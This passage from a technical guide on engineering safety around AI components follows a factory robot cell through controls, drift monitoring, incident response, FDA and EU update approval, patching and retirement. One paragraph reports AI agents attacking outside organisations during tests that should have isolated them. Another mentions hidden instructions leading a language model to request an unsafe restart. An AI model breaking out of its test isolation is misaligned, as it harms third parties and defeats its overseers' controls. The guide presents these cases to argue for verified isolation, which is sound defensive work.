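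Language models show the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that voting among programs written by language models achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

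None of these tests involved a person detector, but earlier work on computer vision had similar findings. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) found correlated errors among neural networks that used the same sensor, and warns against assuming independence even with different data sources. The experiments did not compare physically different sensors, such as cameras and radar, so they do not rule out a larger benefit from combining such sensors.

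The nuclear industry's established defence against this problem in conventional software is to use different designs, according to *GURU* (2026). For AI, ISO/IEC suggest different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. In the robot cell, a laser scanner would probably add more protection than a third camera model, because darkness and an unusual vest affect it differently than they affect cameras.

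The builder can also measure how often the detectors miss the same person, and should count these misses per person rather than per image. If two technicians stand in the cell and each detector finds a different one, both detectors have made an error, but together they have missed nobody. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures at this level of detail, but so far they have been tested only on images from a driving simulator.

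### People as a safeguard

Companies often name a human supervisor as the final safeguard. This works only if the supervisor is paying attention, has enough time to react, and has the authority to stop the machine.

In many uses, people react too slowly to prevent harm. Rueß and Burton note that an automatic emergency brake in a car has to act faster than any person could. Suppose a supervisor watches the robot cell on a screen and takes two seconds to notice a danger and press the stop button. Using two seconds instead of 0.2 in the earlier calculation increases the protective distance from 1.15 to 5.83 metres, and a technician who squeezes through the gap beside the conveyor is already much closer than that.

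It is hard to stay attentive when almost nothing happens. If the cell runs 4,000 hours a year and someone enters once every two years, the supervisor watches for 8,000 hours to catch one entry. A monitor could help by alerting the supervisor, but only if its false alarms are rare. Someone who approves 200 routine requests a day may also stop reading them.

The company can measure a supervisor's performance with unannounced drills. If the supervisor reacts in time in all 30 drills, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the supervisor fails at most about one time in ten. To support the back-up failure probability of 0.001 used earlier, the company would need about 3,000 drills without a failure. Few companies could justify running that many, so they should not assume such a low failure probability for a human back-up in the safety calculation.

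A supervisor may also hesitate if every stop costs a production bonus or requires a manager's permission. Anyone near the robot should be able to stop it without asking. Restarting it should be harder, because a mistaken restart is more likely to injure someone than a mistaken stop.

In the F-16 trial, guardrails could override the pilot, which makes sense because strong forces can cause a pilot to lose consciousness. The pilot could also disengage the system, and did so to end one test. Designers have to decide in advance whether the person or the system takes precedence in each situation, and train people accordingly.

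People are most useful when the process is slow or already in a safe state. A technician restarting a robot from outside the fence, for example, can take a minute to decide. The guidance on AI in operational technology calls for human involvement in active control, but this is much harder to follow while a fast robot arm is moving.

### Protecting the controls from attackers

An attacker may try to disable the monitor, raise the speed limit or block the stop signal instead of fooling the detector. The table lists controls against these attacks for the robot cell, with a simple test for each. The builder should run these tests with nobody inside the fence.

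| Control | In the robot cell | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Network separation | The detector's computer can reach the camera and the safety controller, but not the office network or the internet | Try to open other connections from that computer |
| Least privilege | The computer can send "stop", but cannot restart the arm or change its limits | Send forbidden commands from the detector's account |
| Checks on inputs | Each image has a time, a sequence number and a signature; the arm stops if images repeat or arrive late | Replay a recording of the empty cell |
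| Checks on commands | The controller accepts only listed commands within fixed limits | Request a speed above the limit |
| Stop that bypasses the AI | The emergency button and a switch on the gate cut power to the arm directly | Turn off the AI computer and press the button |

Each control has gaps. A signature shows that an image came from the camera, but it doesn't reveal whether someone has taped a misleading pattern to the wall. Network separation doesn't protect against an infected memory stick that a technician plugs in. Permissions tend to grow, for example when a supplier receives remote access for one repair and nobody removes it afterwards.

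Checks on commands matter especially when a language model handles requests. The controller should accept only a short list of fixed commands from the model and should verify the conditions for each command itself. If a hidden instruction causes the model to request a restart while the gate is open, the controller still blocks it.

Someone also has to verify that the separation works in practice. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its AI agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test that should have kept them isolated. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

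The robot's builder therefore needs more evidence of isolation than a network diagram. This applies even to a visitor counter at usage level D, because that level assumes the AI cannot affect the safety function. An independent tester should try to reach the safety controller and the outside world from the AI's computer, and try again whenever the network changes.

The stop that bypasses the AI limits the damage if the other controls fail. It should not depend on the AI's computer, network or power supply. The Triton attackers could reprogram the refinery's safety controllers over the network. A gate switch that cuts the power through a simple relay has no program to replace, so an attacker would have to go to the cell and tamper with the wiring.

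## Controls during monitoring, updating and retirement

The approval of the robot cell rests on assumptions, for example that entries happen once every two years and mostly in daylight. Once the robot is running, the company can check whether these assumptions hold. ISO/IEC suggest collecting performance data during operation and considering action when the assumptions behind a system's safety no longer apply.

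The detector would miss people too rarely for the company to notice a rise in its miss rate by waiting for misses. Even if the rate rose to 0.0011, more than five times the limit, the cell would average one miss in about 1,800 years. The company therefore has to monitor the conditions that determine the miss rate.

### What to record in service

The table lists what the company might record and which assumption each record tests. As before, the figures for the robot are illustrative.

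| Record | Assumption | Example of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Entries while the arm is running | Someone enters about once every two years | Three entries in one year |
| Light, camera position and arm speed | The cell stays within the tested conditions | Technicians start to work more at dusk |
| Near misses | The arm stops in time | The arm stops 20 centimetres from a technician |
| Monitor activations | Camera images resemble those in the tests | The monitor rejects twice as many images after a camera repair |
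| Signs of attack | The robot runs the tested model with the tested settings | The model file fails its hash check, or false alarms suddenly cease |

Three entries in one year could be chance, but if the true rate were one every two years, three or more would occur in only about one year in 70. If the true rate is three a year, the detector's permitted failure probability drops from 0.0002 to about 0.00003, and the unchanged detector would no longer be adequate.

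The detector cannot record the people it misses, so the company needs a second source of information. Technicians also enter through the gate after switching off the arm. If the detector stays on, the company can check its output against the gate switch's record of every visit. With 20 visits a week, this provides about 1,000 tests a year at no risk. But people who come through the gate usually walk upright, so these tests reveal little about how well the detector picks up a technician who squeezes past the conveyor.

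A change in monitor activations can be hard to interpret. If activations stop, for example, the camera images may have improved or the monitor may have crashed. The company should copy its logs to a computer where the robot's accounts cannot alter them, because an intruder who changes the detector's threshold may delete the record of the change.

Public reporting systems do not replace these records. *AEGIS*, a paper on the oversight of medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because that is not a reportable event. A hospital could therefore use a detector that gets slightly worse every month without anyone having to report it.

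### A drift check for the detector

Suppose the factory moves a shift, and dusk's share of entries rises from 1% to 10%. With the earlier miss rates of one in 10,000 in daylight and one in 100 at dusk, the expected miss rate becomes:

**0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011**

Entries while the arm is running are too rare to show this change, so the company tracks visits through the gate instead, which happen 20 times a week. After every 100 visits, or about five weeks, it counts how many took place at dusk. It has to choose how many dusk visits trigger an alarm.

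| Dusk visits that trigger an alarm | False alarms if the share is still 1% | Chance of an alarm after 100 visits if the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | One in about 14 months | 99.8% |
| 5 or more | One in about 28 years | 98% |
| 8 or more | One in more than 10,000 years | 79% |

Five is a reasonable choice. If the shift changes just after a check, the alarm will almost certainly come five weeks later. If it changes partway through a block of 100 visits, the alarm may not come until the following check, but it should nearly always come within ten weeks.

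The delay matters because the detector is already exceeding its limit. At a miss rate of 0.0011, five weeks of operation carry about half the risk tolerable for a whole year. The company could check more often, but each check would then use a smaller sample, which would lead to more false alarms or more missed changes.

The rule is also slow to detect small changes. If dusk's share rises only to 2%, the miss rate becomes 0.0003, which is 50% above the limit, but the rule would take nearly two years on average to raise an alarm. A second rule based on a year of visits could help. Better still, the company could install lamps or leave a margin between the detector's expected miss rate and the limit.

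The check works only if dangerous entries follow the same daily pattern as ordinary visits. If brackets jam mostly in the evening, the company should also record when they jam. A rise to 0.0011 would make no practical difference behind a working light curtain, where the detector may miss one person in five.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose a technician reaches past the conveyor at dusk, the detector misses him, and he stops the arm with the emergency button. This near miss is strong evidence against the claimed miss rate of one person in 5,000, because the detector's failure would be 50 times as likely if the true rate were one in 100.

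The company should keep the arm switched off until it has a safe way to continue. If it knows that poor light is the cause, it can run the arm only in daylight. If it does not know the cause, that restriction may not help, so it should fall back on equipment that does not need the detector, such as the light curtain with the gap beside the conveyor locked.

The investigators should save the camera images, model file, settings and logs before anyone restarts the computer or reinstalls the software. They can then run these images through a clean copy of the approved model. If the copy also misses the technician, the model probably has a weakness, although he may have been wearing a pattern that an attacker designed. If the copy detects him, they should look for a changed threshold, a delayed message or a replaced file.

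The repair determines what the company has to approve again. If the company installs lamps, it has to test the detector under them, but the model stays the same. If it retrains the model, it has to test the new version in daylight as well. ISO/IEC also recommend adding reported incidents to the test scenarios, so that later versions have to detect a technician in the same position. Other factories that use the model need a warning before the repair is ready, because their technicians face the same danger.

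Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices suggest that monitoring matters most soon after authorisation. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 950 such devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

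These figures do not show that 94% of the devices were safe. Some had been on the market only briefly, and a manufacturer that does not look for problems will find fewer reasons to recall a device. But the early recalls suggest that ordinary use soon reveals problems that the evidence for authorisation did not.

### Why an update needs new tests

Retraining adjusts parameters that the detector uses for every image, so an update meant to correct one kind of miss can cause others. Tests of the old version are therefore not enough to approve the new one.

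*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that one trained version of a model, or "checkpoint", does not describe the version its developer trains next, so the accuracy declared under the EU AI Act should be a property of the "recipe" that produces the versions. This would help customers know what to expect from future updates. But a robot runs one version at a time, so its builder also has to test that version.

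Regression testing runs the old tests again on the new version. The team should compare individual results as well as totals, because matching totals don't rule out new failures. For example, if each version misses two people in 15,000 recorded entries, but they are different people, the update has introduced two new failures, and the team needs to know what the newly missed people were doing.

Reusing the same test can make a poor model look good. If the team trains ten versions that each have a 5% chance of passing the 15,000-entry test by luck, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should therefore choose a version using one set of entries and test it on another set that nobody has used.

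A staged release can then reveal problems that the recorded entries do not contain. The new detector first runs in "shadow mode", where it receives live images while the old version still controls the arm. If the two detectors disagree, a person reviews the images. The builder next installs the new version in a few cells, and later in the rest, while keeping the old version ready to restore. The FDA is considering a step similar to shadow mode for generative AI in medicine, in which a device would operate without affecting care, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*.

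With 20 visits a week in each cell, ten cells would need about 75 weeks to collect 15,000 visits, while 1,000 cells would need less than a week. However, a trial that short would miss seasonal conditions, such as winter evenings if it ran in June. Neither trial would reveal a backdoor if nobody brought its trigger into a cell.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA permission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specific changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts, and the current edition, issued in August 2025, keeps them. The table applies them to the motorised X-ray arm.

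| Part | Content | Example for the X-ray arm |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific planned changes and the performance they should achieve | Retrain the detector once a year to miss fewer hands |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing the update | Test each version on patients whose images nobody used in training, against fixed limits |
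| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | A more sensitive detector may stop the arm too often and prolong examinations |

The protocol should state what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift. If the manufacturer cannot resolve a version's failure to meet the agreed criteria, it should record the result and not release the version. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

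The 2024 text also recommends comparing each version with both the original device and the latest modified version. If a manufacturer allowed each update to miss up to 10% more hands than the version before it, five updates could increase misses by 61% while each passed its comparison with the previous version. A comparison with the original would reveal the decline.

A plan cannot cover a change to the device's intended use, so the manufacturer could not use one to turn the X-ray detector into a fall alarm. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what these updates may change.

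The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the developers had to show that it was not inferior to the previous version for subgroups of patients. They kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

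Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 72% of the plans included all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. The researchers used FDA databases, so some plans that seem incomplete may contain elements that were not made public.

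*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans. Both counts could be right if the studies selected devices differently, but together they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025. Both studies still found that most devices had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of the plans a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models. The industry association AdvaMed objects to the guidance as inconsistent with the law that created the plans, according to BioWorld's *AdvaMed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*.

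The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this advance description must be. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out that neither the EU nor the US rules explicitly require a claim about the failure rate of future versions. A manufacturer could therefore follow its plan exactly and still release an unsafe detector, if it had not derived the acceptance criteria from the hazard analysis.

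Advance plans are harder to write when another company supplies the model. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026), manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and the FDA asked for comments by 19 October 2026. Manufacturers can already reduce the problem by contracting for a fixed model version that the supplier may not replace without notice.

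### Security patches and safety approval

A security flaw may need a repair within days, while safety tests can take weeks. If the robot's builder waits for the tests, an attacker may exploit the flaw in every robot cell, but installing an untested patch may delay the stop signal in all of them.

Delaying a patch gives attackers more time to study a published flaw and exploit it, but a faulty patch can cause harm without an attacker. If an attack or a faulty patch would each disable the detector completely, whether to patch immediately depends on which is more likely, and the builder may have no good estimate of either probability.

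Good design makes this choice less frequent. The builder can put remote access and other exposed software on a separate computer that has no part in the stop, then patch that computer quickly without changing the detector. For the remaining parts, the builder can agree on tests with the safety assessor before a flaw appears, as in this example.

| Part to patch | Possible effect on safety | Agreed test |
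|---|---|---|
| Separate computer for remote access | None, if the separation works | Check that it still cannot reach the safety controller |
| Operating system of the detector's computer | The stop may come later or not at all | Compare outputs on recorded images, repeat the stopping tests and simulate a crash |
| Library that does the model's calculations | The detector may give different outputs | Compare outputs and stopping times; if any output differs, test it as a new version |
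| The model | Any detection may change | Run all the tests for a retrained detector |

Comparing outputs before and after the patch can avoid much of the retesting. If the patched system gives exactly the same output for every recorded image, the earlier tests remain good evidence about the model. They provide no evidence about timing, so the builder still has to measure how long the arm takes to stop. The FDA's guidance allows a similar approach in medicine, because it lists updated operating systems among the changes a plan may include.

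While the tests run, the company can disconnect the robot from outside networks, disable the vulnerable function, or lock the cell and rely on the light curtain. Each restriction should have an end date and a named person responsible, because blocking remote access, for example, may also keep the supplier from receiving fault reports. If no restriction removes the danger, the company can stop the arm until the patch is ready.

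A hospital cannot always switch off a ventilator, and a carmaker cannot keep the public away from a car's camera. Before an emergency, manufacturers of such machines need to have tested a reduced mode, such as running a ventilator without its network connection.

### Reuse in a new application

Reusing a model for a new purpose changes the hazards, even if the model itself is not updated. Suppose a factory uses a person detector on an isolated computer to count visitors, and a manager wants it to decide when a driverless cleaning machine may start. The model, camera and building stay the same, but failing to detect a person could now lead the machine to run them over, rather than just making the count in a report wrong.

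The company has to start again with a hazard analysis. It cannot rely on the old "not safety-related" classification, because that applied to the visitor counter. Abbaspour and colleagues found a related problem in hands-off driving, where a function without an integrity grade could still contribute to a hazard.

If the supplier measured misses separately for crouching people and poor light, the company can use those old results where the conditions match. The required failure rate, the other safeguards and the safe state must come from the new analysis. Under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must, where relevant, tell the company about known limitations and failure modes.

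The same reasoning applies when a company moves the robot, speeds up its arm or sells it second-hand. A buyer who receives only the old certificate may not know that the approval assumed a locked gate and lamps above the conveyor.

### Retirement

Before the company removes the detector, it has to decide what will protect people afterwards. If the robot stays in use, the company should install the replacement, for example a laser scanner, test it in the finished cell and connect it to the stop. It should disconnect the detector only after these steps. The arm should have no power during the change.

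The order matters because the controller stops the arm when it no longer receives the detector's regular signal. A worker who wants to restart production might bridge the connection with a wire that imitates the signal, and the arm would then run with nothing to detect people. After the work, an engineer should look for such wires and trigger the new stop from several positions.

Removing AI that is not part of a safety function can also increase risk. If a model slowed the arm when someone came near, the light curtain will have to act more often once the model is switched off. The company should recalculate the curtain's requirement before it switches off the model.

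The factory should next revoke the passwords, certificates and remote access that belong to the old system, including accounts at the supplier. Someone may have copied a password that the factory's network would still accept after the controller is erased. An engineer can check that access has been revoked by trying to connect with the old credentials.

The camera footage and the learned parameters, or weights, may be stored in several places, such as the controller, backup disks, a cloud account and the supplier's test computer. The company needs a list of these copies to erase them all. Memory chips may retain data after an ordinary deletion, so the company should use a secure erasure method or destroy the chips before it sells or scraps the equipment.

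The robot's owner should not erase everything at once, because investigators may later need to find out why the arm injured someone, and other factories may still use the same model. According to the FDA's guidance, makers of medical devices must keep records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after they release it for sale. The robot's owner could similarly keep the test results, incident reports and one encrypted copy of the weights on a disk without a network connection, and set a date to destroy them. It can delete footage of its workers sooner, unless the law or an open investigation requires keeping the footage.
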